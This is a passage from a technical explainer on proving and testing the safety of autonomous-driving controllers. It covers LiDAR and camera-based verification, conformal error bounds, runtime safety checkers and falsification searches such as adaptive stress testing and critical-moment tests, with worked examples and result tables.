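Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car ten times with each 21-ray network, first with most reflective surfaces in the corridor covered and then with them uncovered. Counting their results by whether Verisig had verified the network gives:

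| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

With the surfaces covered, verified networks did no better than the others, so these counts don't support Ivanov and colleagues' claim that verification is "strongly correlated with safe performance" in this setting. With the surfaces uncovered, two verified networks completed only two of their 20 runs safely.

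The crashes do not contradict the proofs, because the model's disturbance set did not include missing LiDAR rays. A laser ray that reflects off a shiny surface may not return, and the LiDAR then registers open space where there is a wall. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five rays near the corner in simulation, one of the verified networks was safe in only 24 per cent of runs. They tried to train a network that could handle missing rays but did not succeed with the methods available then.

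## What changes when the controller drives from camera images?

The proofs for the racing car left out missing laser returns, but Ivanov and colleagues could at least write down a formula for the rays that do return. A camera image has no such formula. The brightness of a pixel depends on where the car is, and also on the sun, the wetness of the road, dirt on the lens and whatever else is in view. This leaves one unknown in the closed loop:

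$$\text{image} = p(x, \xi), \qquad u = \pi(\text{image}), \qquad \dot x = f(x, u)$$

The engineer knows the network $\pi$ and the vehicle's equations $f$, but not how the camera $p$ turns the state $x$ and the surrounding conditions $\xi$ into an image. The disturbance now includes $\xi$ and affects the vehicle through thousands of pixels. Any guarantee has to assume something about the camera or about the errors the network makes in reading its images, and it can fail if that assumption is wrong.

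### Which images can occur?

Most programs for checking image networks let every pixel vary by up to a fixed amount. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) points out that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel, so the permitted amount would have to be too large for the program to prove anything.

Suppose a dark car fills 40 of the 100 pixels in one row of an image, and a network estimates the car's width by adding up the darkness of the pixels. If the car moves sideways by up to one pixel, a pixel at one edge fades by as much as a pixel at the other edge darkens, so the estimate stays at 40. If the same limit on change applies to every pixel and is wide enough to include this movement, every pixel can be anything from white to black, and the estimate can be anything from 0 to 100. Separate limits for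 each pixel narrow the range to between 39 and 41. Describing each pixel as a linear function of the movement gives exactly 40.

Estornell and colleagues enclose the brightness of every pixel between two linear functions of the state. To find these functions, they cut a scene into parts, such as the two arms of a double pendulum, and work out how each part turns or shifts in the image as the state changes. Bound propagation carries these limits through the network, and the equations of motion then give the next set of states.

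Estornell and colleagues tried this on a pendulum, a pole balancing on a cart and a double pendulum. The controllers were six-layer networks that read colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers. At that size, bounding the images took between 4 and 26 seconds per time step. The reachable sets were useful for several steps but loosened over time, especially for the second arm of the double pendulum. The guarantee assumes that the image consists of known parts that move in known ways, as in a drawn pendulum. Street scenes don't meet this condition, and they acknowledge that real scenes would need a further guarantee linking the simulation to reality.

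### Networks that imitate the camera

If nobody can write down a formula for the camera, an engineer can train a second network to produce the image for each state, so that the whole loop consists of known equations. In 2022 Katz and colleagues did this for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that another network cannot distinguish from real ones. A GAN also takes a few random numbers as input, so it can produce different images of the same state.

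A proof has to cover a whole range of those random numbers, but they have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which weather or lighting the range includes. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed them in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, so their model produces exactly one image per state. On a simulated braking task, the computed limits on the safety margin were on average 0.48 metres apart, compared with 1.83 metres for a GAN. However, the proof doesn't cover any variation in lighting.

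The controller reads greyscale images of 96 by 96 pixels. It has two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by a layer of 64 neurons. The car starts 6 to 8 metres from a stopped vehicle at about 6 metres per second, and must stop within two seconds, no more than 3.5 metres from the vehicle and without hitting it. After 800 seconds of computing, the program had determined whether the car would meet these requirements for 44 per cent of the starting states. The other 56 per cent remained undecided.

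*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the variation but ties it to a physical quantity, the height of the sun. The model takes this height as an input, from the horizon to directly overhead, so a proof covers every height in that range. The model also allows the sun to jump from one height to another between frames.

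Their task is also emergency braking, with images of 32 by 32 pixels taken 20 times a second. One network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle, and another, with layers of 400 and 300 neurons, sets the brakes. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. Akinwande and colleagues divided these starting states into 10,000 cells and compared their results with those of Cai and colleagues, who had introduced the task in 2025:

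| Model of the camera | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images (Cai and colleagues) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Same GAN (Akinwande and colleagues) | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Sun-height model, colour images (Akinwande and colleagues) | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The period of 11.9 seconds is long enough for every run to end, so this is a stronger kind of result than the cruise-control proof that stopped while both cars were still moving. But the task is easier than it looks from the table. The simulated car slows at 2.5 metres per second squared even without a brake command, and at 7.9 with full braking. At these rates, it stops in time from about 39 per cent of the starting states even if the network never brakes, and it crashes from about 32 per cent whatever the network does. The images can affect the outcome only in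 the remaining 30 per cent or so.

The colour result also uses a simpler distance-estimation network than the original task did. The original network has 1.73 million weights and is off by 17 centimetres on average, while the simpler one has 98,000 weights and is off by 38 centimetres. In ten GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues could verify 10 cells with the original network and 120 with the simpler one. An engineer who wants a proof may therefore have to accept less accurate perception.

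None of these proofs applies to a car with a real camera. To transfer one, the engineer would have to show that the imitation $\hat p$ and the real camera lead to nearly the same command in every state and under all the conditions considered:

$$\big| \pi(\hat p(x)) - \pi(p(x, \xi)) \big| \le \varepsilon$$

The verifier could then treat $\varepsilon$ as one more disturbance. Geng, Li and colleagues train their model partly to reproduce the commands, and its average error is 2.5 per cent of full braking. They measured this average on images from the driving simulator CARLA, and it does not limit the largest error. Akinwande and colleagues also trained on CARLA images, and state that their model has no formal connection to the camera it replaces.

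### Assuming a limit on the error

Many controllers first estimate the state from the image and then act on the estimate. An engineer can then leave the images out of the analysis and assume only that the estimate is wrong by a limited amount:

$$\hat x = x + e, \qquad |e| \le \bar e$$

The error $e$ is now an ordinary disturbance, except that it acts on the measurement instead of the vehicle. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, apply the game equation for worst-case traffic to this problem. The controller is fixed, so only the error is left to choose, and at every state the equation uses the error that pushes the vehicle fastest towards failure.

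Lin and colleagues tested this on the taxiing aircraft, which moves at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line for 20 seconds. A deep network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and a simple formula computes the steering from those estimates. The network's size makes no difference because the method doesn't analyse the network. Solving the equation took at most two seconds because the model has only three state variables.

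The result depends on how large an error the analysis allows. Lin and colleagues set limits on the error based on the network's errors on a test set of simulated images. The aircraft provably stays on the runway when the limits cover 99.68 per cent of those errors, but when they cover 99.7 per cent, a sequence of permitted errors steers it off the runway. Changing the two numbers in the steering formula made the aircraft safe under the wider limits too.

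The limits contain the errors for 99.68 per cent of images, but the share of runs in which every error stays within them can be much lower. If the errors were independent and the aircraft used one image a second, all 20 errors would stay within the limits in 94 per cent of 20-second runs. At 20 images a second, this would happen in only 28 per cent. Errors in neighbouring images usually resemble each other, so the true figure may be higher, but the test set cannot show by how much. If an error falls outside the limits, the proof no longer applies, though an accident need not follow.

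For a lunar rover, Lin and colleagues let the error grow with the time since the rover last switched on its headlights. The controller was a neural network, so they first used α,β-CROWN to bound its steering for all permitted errors, which took about half an hour. They then found the states from which a collision was possible within five seconds. For a version with a conventional controller, they simulated 10,000 random error sequences from every state on the grid, but the simulations missed many of the unsafe states.

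### An error limit from recorded runs

*Conformal prediction* derives an error limit from data without assuming any particular probability distribution. Suppose an engineer drives 99 test runs towards an obstacle and writes down the largest distance error in each. If the next run is of the same kind, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error is therefore at least 95 per cent. If that recorded error is 0.4 metres, then 0.4 metres becomes the limit. In general, with $N$ runs and a permitted failure probability $\alpha$, the limit is the recorded error with the rank

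$$\big\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \big\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A verifier can then treat every error of up to 0.4 metres as possible and try to prove that the car stops in time. If it succeeds, the car can hit the obstacle only in a run whose error exceeds the limit:

$$P(\text{crash}) \le P(\text{largest error} > 0.4 \text{ m}) \le 5\%$$

The proof of safety relies on the error limit, which is a statistical estimate. The 95 per cent is an average over all the test sets the engineer might have recorded. About nine in ten sets of 99 runs give a limit that covers between 91 and 98 per cent of future runs.

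Taking the largest error of each run matters because errors within a run are not independent. Setting a separate limit for each of 90 time steps instead, with the 5 per cent divided equally among them, would take at least 1,799 runs, compared with 19 for a single limit on the largest error.

If the network is accurate in some places and poor in others, a single limit is looser than necessary where the network is accurate. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) divide the states into regions and give each region its own limit and share of the permitted failure probability. They choose the regions with one set of runs and calculate the limits with another, because reusing the first set would make the limits too low.

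The first test is Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. One network, with two convolutional layers and two layers of 100 neurons, estimates the car's position from greyscale images of 400 by 600 pixels. A second network, with two layers of 16 neurons, drives the car. Over 90 time steps at the 95 per cent level, using seven regions made the reachable sets 21 per cent smaller than the best result from limits that varied only with time, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. In 2,000 further simulated runs, the error stayed within the limits 95.2 per cent of the time.

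The second test uses a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using 21 laser rays. A network and a filter estimate the car's position relative to the track, and a simple rule steers the car fully left or fully right. For five seconds, the computed sets stay about 21 centimetres from the walls, again with 95 per cent confidence. The calculation took roughly 210 hours.

These results hold only if future runs come from the same source as the recorded ones. Geng, Waite and colleagues blurred the Mountain Car images to imitate poor conditions that the network had not trained on, and describe this as a test under changed conditions. But they blurred the runs used to calculate the limits in the same way, so the guarantee covers blur of a kind already in the data. It would not cover a new condition, such as rain that appears only after a car goes on sale.

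The verifier also cannot make up for a shortage of runs. With $N$ runs, conformal prediction cannot give a finite limit for a failure probability below $1/(N+1)$. An engineer using it to prove that at most one encounter in a million ends in a crash would need 999,999 recorded encounters. That is in the same range as the three million crash-free encounters that the rule of three requires.

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) gives a probabilistic limit on how far a camera-driven controller's actions can deviate over a run. It cites Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), who use reachability to bound the error in a camera's estimated position and direction.

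### End-to-end driving networks

In an *end-to-end* driving system, a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands or a planned path. No published closed-loop guarantee appears to cover such a network at the scale of commercial cars or leading research systems. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, finds that most papers report better benchmark scores and that formal verification is much less developed. A company might have an unpublished proof, but it too would have lacked a formula for the camera.

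Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, analysed four small steering networks, with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons, that drive a car in CARLA at a constant 20 mph (32 km/h). For points along the route, they made one image in clear weather and another from the same spot in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended the two:

$$\text{image}(s) = \text{clear} + s\,(\text{fog} - \text{clear}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

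Bound propagation then computes a bound on the change in steering that holds for every strength $s$ at once. The proof covers individual images and does not extend to the new images the network would receive once the car drifted off its path.

Ghalan and colleagues connect the bound to driving by calculating that a steering error of 0.84 degrees held for 1.85 seconds would move the car the 67 centimetres to the edge of its lane. They chose 1.85 seconds to fit laps on which the car began to leave its lane. A network passes if its steering error, averaged over the whole lap, stays below 0.84 degrees for every combination of strengths along the road.

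The method's verdict matched the simulated driving in 10 of 12 cases, excluding clear weather, where the test is trivial. In the other two, the method rejected a network that had kept the car in its lane. The agreement provides limited reassurance, because a pull to the left on one half of the lap can cancel a pull to the right on the other.

The average steering error was misleading in two cases. On one of the two roads, the network trained only in clear weather left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog and in full-strength low sun, although its average error was only 69 and 37 per cent of the limit. The method rejected the network because its error exceeded the limit at intermediate strengths. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay "between the test cases", but the car had failed at full strength.

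### Guaranteeing a checker instead

Engineers can also leave the driving network unverified and prove that a simpler program around it keeps the car safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces this idea to the *Simplex* architecture, in which a verified basic controller takes over from a more capable one when safety is at risk. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes three components: a fallback such as braking, a monitor that measures the remaining safety margin, and a rule for intervening. If the car starts in a certified state, these components keep it safe whatever the network outputs, as in online verification of plans.

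This guarantee assumes that the monitor's information is correct. A car that travels at 15 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 21.75 metres to stop. If the measured gap to a stationary obstacle is 25 metres, the monitor calculates a margin of 3.25 metres and leaves the network in control. But if that measurement is 4 metres too long, the true gap is 21 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at 3 metres per second even if it starts its fallback at once.

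With a known limit $\varepsilon$ on how much too long the measurement can be, the monitor can correct for this. It lets the network continue only as long as

$$\hat d - \varepsilon - v\tau - \frac{v^2}{2b} \ge 0$$

where $\hat d$ is the measured gap, $v$ the speed, $\tau$ the reaction time and $b$ the braking. If other road users also stay within the disturbance set $W$ for which the engineer designed the fallback, no crash is possible. The crash probability is therefore at most

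$$\gamma \le P(\text{perception error above } \varepsilon) + P(w \notin W)$$

The driving network no longer appears in this bound, but the perception system does, and its error probability has to come from data.

A limit on the distance error also does not help if the system overlooks a pedestrian completely, because there is then no measured distance to correct. Lin and colleagues' error model has the same gap, since it describes errors in estimated position, not missing objects. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which describes a program that accepts or rejects a network's plans, warns that end-to-end networks may miss road users who matter for safety. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether a planned path matches the network's written description of the manoeuvre. This can reveal a contradiction, but if the network overlooks a pedestrian, the path may match the description and still lead the car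 into the pedestrian.

Tests of checkers have often avoided this problem. *Argus* (2025) notes that some earlier checkers assume perfect perception, and that researchers tested two others in a highway simulation without real sensor input. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the main difficulty is keeping formal safety mechanisms effective despite perception noise, sensor delays and unpredictable people.

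Giving the checker its own sensor, such as a radar, helps only if the two systems fail in different situations. Suppose the camera network misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters and the radar once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10 million encounters. If the radar always fails when the camera does, both miss once in 10,000 encounters, and the checker adds no protection. Showing that the failures are independent would require a very large number of recorded encounters, because joint failures would be rare.

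## How are worst cases sought when the driving software cannot be analysed?

When engineers cannot write equations for the camera or bound the errors of the network that reads its images, they can still use *falsification*. They simulate the whole car and search for a disturbance that makes it break a stated requirement. They only have to choose disturbances and observe the results, so the method works on driving software of any size. Falsification has the same aim as Ma and Peng's computation of the worst manoeuvre, and the same limitation that a search which finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

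### Scoring how close a test came to failure

A result of "pass" or "fail" does not tell a search program what to try next. Engineers therefore use a *robustness score* $\rho$, which is positive when the requirement holds and negative when it fails. Suppose a following car must always keep a gap $d$ of at least the distance it travels in one second at its speed $v$. The score is the smallest margin during the run:

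$$\rho = \min_t \big[\, d(t) - (1\ \text{s}) \times v(t) \,\big]$$

Let both cars start at 20 metres per second, 30 metres apart. The lead car brakes for three seconds and then holds its speed. The follower reacts after one second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared until it matches the lead car's speed. The margins in metres, taken once a second, are:

| Lead car's braking | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Score |
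|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 m/s² | 10 | 7.5 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 m/s² | 10 | 7 | 4 | −1 | −5 | −5 |

The first two runs pass, but the drop from 8 to 2.5 shows that harder braking is worth trying. The requirement first fails when braking reaches about 5.3 metres per second squared. At 6, the cars collide shortly after the last column.

For more complicated requirements, engineers use *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about signals over time. "Always" and "and" take the minimum of the scores they combine, while "eventually" and "or" take the maximum, so even a rule that the follower must restore a short gap within two seconds gets a single score. Slides by the Toyota Research Institute of North America show two signals that satisfy the same rule with scores of 5 and 0.5.

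The score can be awkward to minimise. In the example, the smallest margin occurs at three seconds when braking is just below 4.7 metres per second squared and at four seconds when it is above, so the slope of the score changes abruptly at that braking value. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes smooth approximations that avoid these abrupt changes. It also warns that variables with large values can dominate a score that mixes units, such as metres and radians. Rescaling the variables helps, but the engineer may not know their ranges in advance.

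### Searching without slopes

Ma and Peng's search followed the slope of the harm and needed a simulation that could restart from any state. Restarting is seldom practical for a complete driving system, because its state includes the memory of its tracking software and neural networks. A tiny change can also switch the car's decision from waiting to going, and a slope measured on one side of that switch does not predict the harm on the other side. Estimating slopes from whole runs would take more than four hours for each round of the search, with 500 steering values and 30 seconds per simulation.

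Many programs therefore describe a test by a few numbers and let an evolutionary algorithm vary them. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested the emergency braking of Autoware Mini, a complete open-source driving system, in this way. Three numbers define each test: the car's target speed, the pedestrian's walking speed and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off. The program simulates 20 combinations and selects "parents" from them, favouring the most dangerous. It mixes the parents' numbers, makes small random changes and simulates the new combinations, then keeps the most dangerous cases for the next round.

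Searching over only three numbers is quick, but it excludes many failures. For example, no test can include a pedestrian who hesitates halfway across, however long the program runs.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* lets the disturbance change at every time step and rewards failures that are also likely. Researchers first used it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph (40 km/h).

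At each step, the program chooses the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. A run that ends without a collision costs 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. Each step before a collision costs

$$\log(1 + M)$$

where $M$ is the distance of the chosen action from average behaviour, measured in standard deviations. The highest total therefore goes to a collision that requires little unusual behaviour.

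Koren and colleagues compared two search methods. Monte Carlo tree search tries sequences of actions and extends the promising ones. It returns to an earlier moment by replaying the same actions from the start, so it does not need the restart function that Kou found lacking in CarSim. Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward.

| Scenario | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: points | Reinforcement learning: simulator steps | Reinforcement learning: points | At fault |
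|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting near the lane | 491 million | −131 | 800,000 | −62 | Pedestrian |
| One pedestrian, starting 2 metres further back | 1.85 million | −38 | 800,000 | −1.7 | Car |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 | Pedestrian |

Koren and colleagues write that reinforcement learning needed less than 1 per cent as many steps as tree search, which is true only of the first and third scenarios. For this comparison, they multiplied the average length of a tree search by 100 to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence. In the second scenario, a single tree search found a collision after 18,500 steps on average, while reinforcement learning took 800,000 to settle on its solution.

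The points are also a poor measure of likelihood. In the study's model, the actions follow a normal distribution, so the logarithm of their probability falls by $M^2/2$, but the score falls by $\log(1+M)$. One action ten standard deviations from average loses 2.4 points, while ten actions at one standard deviation each lose 6.9 in total, even though the ten are more than $10^{19}$ times as probable. The scoring therefore penalises one violent jolt less than a series of ordinary fluctuations. It also penalised the tree search heavily for small sensor errors, without which its score in the first scenario would have been −71 instead of −131.

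Only the second scenario revealed a defect in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues knew that their controller was unsafe and used it to demonstrate the method. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian turned towards the car, so these scenarios give a designer little help in improving the car.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

The same problem arises when the adversary is another vehicle. Reinforcement learning can train a network to control one of the cars near the tested car. The network takes the positions and speeds of nearby cars as input and is rewarded for coming close to a collision. Like Ma and Peng's worst disturbance in the linear case, this adversary responds to the state at every moment. If nothing restricts it, it can swerve into the tested car.

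Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, collected counts of how often the tested car was not to blame for the crashes that various test methods produced:

| Behaviour of the other vehicles | Crashes | Tested car not to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed from random starting positions | 1,109 | 100% |
| AV-Fuzzer, which adapts to the tested car | 192 | 79% |
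| Trained by reinforcement learning | 256–290 | 6–37% |
| DriveFuzz, which sets paths in advance | 31 | 32% |
| Random traffic from the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark | 104 | 24% |

The counts come from separate studies, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. They show that tests can be unfair even without a clever adversary, because cars that hold their speed regardless of what is in front of them cause many crashes.

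Engineers have three main remedies. They can limit the adversary to plausible behaviour, for example by capping its acceleration or penalising it for breaking traffic laws. They can count a crash only if the tested car was to blame. Or they can add the likelihood $p(w)$ of the disturbance to the quantity that the search minimises, as in a formula from *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*:

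$$\rho(w) - \lambda\, p(w)$$

The engineer chooses $\lambda$. The search returns harmless, ordinary driving if $\lambda$ is too large, and crashes that will never happen if it is too small.

It is also hard to decide whether the tested car is to blame for a crash. Suppose another car cuts in and keeps a steady speed while the tested car approaches it at a relative speed of 10 metres per second. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the tested car needs a gap of 6.25 metres to match the other car's speed without hitting it. If the gap is only 5 metres, the tested car hits the other at 4.5 metres per second whatever its software does. But UN Regulation 157 requires the car to avoid a crash at this closing speed only if the gap is more than 11.8 metres. A crash after a cut-in at 8 metres is therefore physically avoidable, but the regulation does not require the car to avoid it. The number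 of failures found in a search depends on which of these limits the engineer adopts.

The Toyota Research Institute of North America describes the difficulty as deciding what exceptions a "never crash" rule should have. Any choice excludes some accidents that really happen. For example, Li and colleagues do not count it as the tested car's failure if another vehicle runs a stop sign and hits it. But people do run stop signs, and a test that leaves them out cannot show whether the tested car watches for them.

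### Building tests around critical moments

Joseph Sifakis of the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences argue that engineers should construct hard tests by calculation instead of searching for them. Their method, introduced in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024), focuses on the moment when a car without right of way must either wait or go.

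Suppose a car is standing at a junction and must cross a 20-metre zone. It accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 4.5 seconds and leaves the zone at 8.9 metres per second. The method assumes the worst lawful traffic, with one car arriving from the side at the speed limit and another vehicle standing still beyond the junction. If the limit is 50 km/h, the arriving car covers 62 metres in 4.5 seconds. The tested car, braking at 5 metres per second squared, needs 8 metres to stop behind the stationary vehicle. It can therefore cross safely only if the arriving car is at least 62 metres away and there are at least 8 metres of free road beyond the junction. The hardest fair test uses these distances, and the engineer then tries values around them.

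Waiting is always safe in such a test, so any crash is the tested car's fault. The test also catches cars that would pass random tests by luck. In an example from Li and colleagues, two cars approach a merge at the same speed and collide only if their distances from it differ by 10 metres or less. If that difference is equally likely to be anything up to 100 metres either way, a car that does not respond to the other one passes 90 per cent of random tests.

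The group tested eight open-source autopilots. Four are modular, with separate components for tasks such as perception and planning, and four are end-to-end learned systems. The first two columns of results show how often each autopilot failed at the switch from waiting to going. The last column shows the share of tests each autopilot failed after passing a harder one, in whichever of four scenarios that share was highest.

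| Autopilot | Type | Merging | Crossing at a yield sign | Failed an easier test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | 0.8% | 55.4% | 3.9% |
| Autoware | Modular | 18.0% | 61.2% | None |
| Carla | Modular | 9.0% | 47.5% | None |
| LGSVL | Modular | 31.5% | 58.1% | None |
| InterFuser | Learned | 5.1% | 65.5% | 3.8% |
| MILE | Learned | 9.5% | 60.3% | 7.3% |
| Transfuser | Learned | 6.8% | 71.5% | 4.2% |
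| LMDrive | Learned | 2.5% | General failure | 4.9% |

These percentages depend on how many tests the engineer places near the critical distances, so they are not crash rates. At the yield sign, many of the failures were not collisions, because two cars being in the 20-metre zone at the same time also counted as a failure. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the learned autopilots are research systems with top speeds of only 4 to 6.5 metres per second (14 to 23 km/h).

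The last column matters most for worst-case testing. If a car crosses safely with the arriving car 62 metres away, an engineer would expect it to do so at 80 metres too. All four learned autopilots and Apollo broke this expectation in at least one scenario. LMDrive, for example, merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres away, but waited when a second car followed that one at 45 metres. Waiting was safe but inconsistent, since the second car should make no difference. Arief and colleagues' upper bound on the crash probability assumes that a harsher disturbance is never safer, so it could be wrong for software like this.

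Li and colleagues also question the assumption that a car that passes a manoeuvre from its start would pass it from every point along the way. For example, a car whose brakes take half a second to respond may stop in time from 20 metres per second. As it slows, it passes through some point at 10 metres per second with its brakes already applied. If a new test starts the car at that point and speed with the brakes released, it travels another 5 metres before it slows and may hit the obstacle. The outcomes can differ because the car's state includes its brake pressure as well as its position and speed.

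Repeating a test can also change the result. In one merging test, five identical runs of InterFuser produced four different outcomes, ranging from waiting safely to colliding. Li and colleagues note that the simulator can supply different sensor data for the same situation, so the autopilot may not be the only cause.

Their results also show why critical tests are not enough. InterFuser and MILE did well when a traffic light turned yellow at the last moment. But both also drove through lights that were already red, so they may have passed this test only because they ignored traffic lights. InterFuser nevertheless had the highest score of the four learned autopilots on all four sets of Carla Leaderboard routes.

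### Finding more than one failure

After repairing one failure, a developer needs to know what others remain. The number of crashes found does not show this, because many crashes can have the same cause. Li and colleagues report that 52 crashes found by a program called DoppelTest came from only four distinct situations. The other crashes repeated these situations and differed only in objects that should not have affected the tested car.

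*Dynasto* (2026) removes such duplicates by measuring how similar the recorded failures are, with a threshold set on about 100 hand-sorted scenarios. It then groups the remaining failures by how they unfold. *ScenicRules* (2026) searches for violations of several traffic rules with different priorities, using 200 common scenarios and 27 based on collision reports. The combinations of rules that a car breaks can reveal trade-offs, such as leaving the lane to avoid a collision.

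The automatic checks can be wrong. In *Bug2Scenario* (2026), 169 of 1,000 DriveFuzz runs triggered at least one check. A manual review found that the recorded labels were wrong in 13 of them and uncertain in another 19. Of the 169 runs, 150 involved a red light and only 23 a collision, so a simple count of these runs would mostly have measured how the software handles traffic lights.

*WM-Cov* (2026) measures how much a set of tests covers by sorting the tests by features such as the setting, the type of interaction and the kind of failure, then counting the categories and pairs of categories that occur. Pairs matter because many failures occur only when a particular behaviour happens in a particular setting. With five settings and four behaviours, five tests can include every setting and every behaviour but only five of the 20 pairs. Covering all 20 would still not show that the car is safe,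 because each pair contains countless possible tests.

Another approach is to map the whole region of failures, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* does with its learned model. The program runs most new tests where the model's prediction of whether the car will pass is uncertain, and the rest at random in case there are failures elsewhere. In the car-following example, a simplified calculation had classified a set of starting states as safe by assuming that the following car could brake at 8 metres per second squared. In the simulation it could brake at only 3, and 0.85 per cent of the supposedly safe states led to a crash. The program located these states, but the task was easier than in the paper's quadrotor example because the problem had few variables and the failures were close together.

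Sorokin and colleagues provide evidence that an ordinary search can miss many failures. Within the same time limit, their improved search found on average 2.1 times as many failures as one that ran every test in a detailed simulator.

A search that finds no failures is in one respect weaker evidence than random testing that finds none. If 3,000 encounters drawn at random from a traffic model produce no crash, the rule of three limits the crash probability to about one in 1,000. The same number of runs from an evolutionary search gives no such limit, because the runs are not drawn at random from the model. They may still be good evidence, since the search is designed to find crashes, but converting them into a probability requires further assumptions.

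Proofs can narrow a search if the control code is available. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) groups the possible sequences of decisions in the code and computes bounds on the robustness score for each group. If the lower bound is positive, no sequence in the group can fail, so the search skips that group. This made finding failures up to 98 per cent faster for a water tank and an engine controller. The method needs a neural-network model of the physical system with a known limit on its error, and such a model is hard to obtain for a car in traffic.

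### From the simulator to the road

The same test often fails in one simulator and passes in another. Sorokin and colleagues tested Autoware Mini in one simulator that models laser sensors and the physics of the vehicle, and in a simpler one that gives the software the true positions of obstacles. A search in the simple simulator may waste time on false alarms, which are crashes that don't occur in the detailed one, and it misses failures that occur only in the detailed one.

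Their program first runs a sample of tests in both simulators and learns where the results agree. During the search, it uses the simple simulator where it predicts agreement and the detailed one everywhere else. It found more failures than the search that used only the detailed simulator, and ran 31 per cent fewer detailed simulations. Choosing the simulator at random did not bring the same gains, so they came from the learned predictions.

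The study counts a failure as confirmed when it occurs in the detailed simulator. Autoware Mini drives a Lexus at the University of Tartu, and the study's second system, the motion planner FrenetiX, drives a Volkswagen van at the Technical University of Munich. The experiments used only simulators, so they do not show how many of the failures would recur in those vehicles.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) addresses the problem that failures found in a simulator often do not occur in the real system. Its method uses a limited number of tests on the target system to correct the simulator's predictions, then picks further tests that are likely to fail in different ways. In driving and robotics tasks, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

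Engineers can find false alarms by repeating simulated crashes on a test track, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian. If 15 of 20 crashes recur, most of the simulator's warnings are sound. But these tests don't reveal failures that the simulator cannot produce. For example, Ivanov and colleagues' racing car crashed near reflective surfaces, which the simulator could not reproduce because the original model did not include missing laser returns.
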